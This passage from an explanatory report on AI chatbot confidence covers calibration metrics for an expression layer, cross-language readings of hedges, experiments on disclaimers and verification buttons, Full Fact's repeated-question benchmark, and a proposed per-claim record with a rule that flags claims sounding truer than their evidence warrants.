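Two of the passes are weaker evidence than they look. The software can't admit an error without a log entry, so the 42 out of 42 only confirms that the code works. The layer also accepts every correction of a claim it hasn't stored, and these make up most of the true corrections it accepted. Among corrections that contradicted a stored claim, it accepted 12 of 27 true ones and 19 of 131 false ones.

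The first two failures are partly due to how the check scored answers, since it treated an assertion as 90% confidence and a high-confidence hedge as 60%. The version that asserted everything was right about 90% of the time, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any claim from any other. But the check also showed that the table made the layer too cautious. The layer's high-confidence hedges were right 96.8% of the time, mostly because they included hundreds of accurate derived claims that the table didn't allow it to assert.

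After these failures, Cochinescu added the AUROC of the wording, which doesn't depend on such percentages. It measures how often a correct claim gets more confident wording than an incorrect one. It was 0.66 when the layer used only agreement between samples and 0.41, worse than guessing, when it used only token probability. The model gave some fluent falsehoods a high token probability, so the layer asserted them while hedging accurate derived claims. Token probability scored 0.57 with a simpler table that ignored origin, so the below-chance score seems to come from combining token probability with the table that used origin.

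Neither result is secure, because the conversations reuse the same 60 facts. When the calculation allows for this, the 95% intervals are 0.30 to 0.57 for token probability and 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement, and both include 0.5. A second set of conversations gave 0.68 for agreement, but it used the same facts.

The layer made the system safer in one respect by reducing confidently stated falsehoods from 8.7% to 1.8%, though the share of questions the system answered also fell, from 92.5% to 83.3%. Without the origin tags, the rate of confidently stated falsehoods was about 3%, so most of the improvement came from the confidence estimates.

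In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that token probability was the best-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions. When a smaller group of models wrote free answers, its calibration error was 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for the models' own hedges. Both errors are large, so a builder should correct either signal before using it to word free answers.

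### What readers take a hedge to mean

Even if the system's credence is accurate, its builder has to know how readers will interpret a phrase such as "probably". Terranova and colleagues collected 80 hedged answers in each of seven languages and asked up to ten people per language to give a lower and an upper limit for how confident the AI seemed. In English the two limits were 23 percentage points apart on average, so a phrase can't convey the difference between 75% and 80%.

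Italian and Hindi speakers tended to read the least certain phrases as more confident than other speakers did, while Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident. Translating an English hedge word for word may therefore change how confident it sounds.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists hedging phrases with the range of confidence each one suggests, then has a model rewrite an answer using phrases that match a target confidence level. A group of language models supplied those ranges, so a builder should check them with real readers. Printing the number beside the phrase, as in "likely (about 80%)", would also help when precision matters.

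Models tend to hedge too little when left to choose their own hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) attributes this to models favoring helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and describes further training that made their hedging better calibrated.

### Hedging the right answers

A hedge helps only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a person telling an AI system which puzzle pieces to place. Of the 210 participants, 43 could see the board with the pieces it had placed. The other 167 had only its messages to go by when they decided whether to accept each move or intervene. Each of these 167 saw one kind of message:

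| Message | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 79.0% | 0.7 points |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 21.5 points |
| With the description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% | 37.3 points |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was uncertain | 50.2% | 60.1% | 10.0 points |

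The researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place the hedges in the third row, which no deployed system could do. The fourth row is more realistic because its hedges were based on the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying wrong moves, so many hedges appeared on correct ones. People were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone.

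The description worked without any estimate of confidence because people could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. An answer about Colbert could similarly give evidence the reader can check, such as "Older dictionaries list the word", instead of saying "I'm fairly sure". But the experiment used puzzle pieces and recorded conversations, so the effect may not be the same size for factual questions.

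### Disclaimers and verification buttons

Many chatbots display the same warning with every answer. Researchers in Germany tested such a warning in the first of two experiments published in 2026. They showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

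The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a check on the warning, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion. People's ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the warning.

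The experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect, but all the information was correct, so it can't show whether a warning protects people from false answers. More fundamentally, a warning that appears on every answer can make people more cautious, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones because it is the same for both.

In the second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either the chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7). The information seemed more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than all at once. This effect is a form of truthiness, because a typing animation is not evidence for a claim, and a builder can easily remove it.

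Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied false information instead. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which gave them a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. Each participant also saw a warning icon, a verification button they had to click, an optional verification button, or none of these.

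The more conversational version won more trust, apparently because people were less inclined to see it as a machine incapable of human judgment. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of the participants checked the information when they could.

Random assignment makes the result for tone fairly convincing. The result for the optional button is weaker because people who chose to click it may have been more suspicious from the start. All the answers in the experiment were false, so it can't show whether checking would preserve people's trust in true ones. Tests of a warning or button should include both true and false answers and measure whether people get better at telling them apart.

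Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered three of them incorrectly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which ones they used. Some still accepted wrong answers, and others distrusted right ones. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. Because participants chose their own sources, the study doesn't show that using a second AI system made them more accurate, but it suggests that access to a search engine isn't enough for people to judge a chatbot's answers reliably.

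### Testing deployed chatbots

Experiments on wording usually hold the answer fixed, but a deployed chatbot may change its answer from one day to the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a chatbot benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects.

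The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. The models were also inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

This design can reveal changes that a single test would miss. It can't give an overall error rate, because 22 questions chosen by fact-checkers aren't a random sample of what people ask. It also doesn't measure what users believe after reading the answers. It suggests that a record of a claim should include the date and place it applies to, since "The fee is £50" may be true in England today but false in Scotland or next year.

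A published correction may not fix the problem either. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about those images and claims.

### A record for one claim

A builder can store the separate quantities together and choose the wording from them. This record uses the invented numbers from the earlier examples about Colbert:

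| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stephen Colbert invented the word "truthiness". |
| Credence | 0.01 |
| Plausibility | 0.90 |
| Predicted acceptance by readers | 75% as plain text, 81% with a photo of Colbert |
| Predicted truthiness added by the photo (m) | 0.21 |
| Sources in favor | 90 articles, all copied from one press release |
| Sources against | 10 articles citing older dictionary entries |
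| Origin of the credence | Calculated from retrieved documents |
| Last checked | December 5, 2026 |
| Answer shown to the user | "No. Older dictionaries list the word. Colbert gave it a new meaning in 2005." |

The credence determines how confident the answer sounds. Here the credence in the denial is 99%, which justifies a plain "no". The expression layer's table would require a hedge because the system derived the conclusion, even though the system's derived claims were usually right. It seems better to tell readers where a claim came from than to make every derived claim sound doubtful. If the claim came from the user, for instance, the system can say "you mentioned that" instead of "I believe".

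When a claim has high plausibility but low credence, the user has probably read it elsewhere, so the answer should address it directly.

A simple rule can then flag claims that sound much truer than the evidence warrants: **flag a claim if its predicted acceptance exceeds its credence by more than 0.30.** The table applies the rule to four claims, again with illustrative numbers:

| Claim | Credence | Predicted acceptance | Gap | What the system does |
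|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | States it |
| Colbert invented "truthiness" (with photo). | 0.01 | 0.81 | +0.80 | Flags it, corrects it and removes the photo |
| "Crotchfruit" won the vote for most outrageous word of 2005. | 0.97 | 0.35 | −0.62 | States it and shows the source |
| Jane Austen was hanged for murder. | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | Denies it if asked |

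The rule uses predicted acceptance instead of m because a reader who believes a myth because of an old news story is as mistaken as one persuaded by a photo. The value of m helps the builder choose a remedy. Removing the photo of Colbert lowers the gap only from 0.80 to 0.74, so the answer also needs an explicit correction.

The threshold of 0.30 is only a starting point. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims deserve a flag, and the system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It then produces 40 correct flags and about 48 wrong ones. The puzzle experiment suggests that so many misplaced warnings could do more harm than good, so the builder should adjust the threshold using claims already known to be true or false.

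The rule also depends on the credence being right. If the system gave the Colbert myth a credence of 0.95, the gap would be −0.14, and the system would state the myth as fact.
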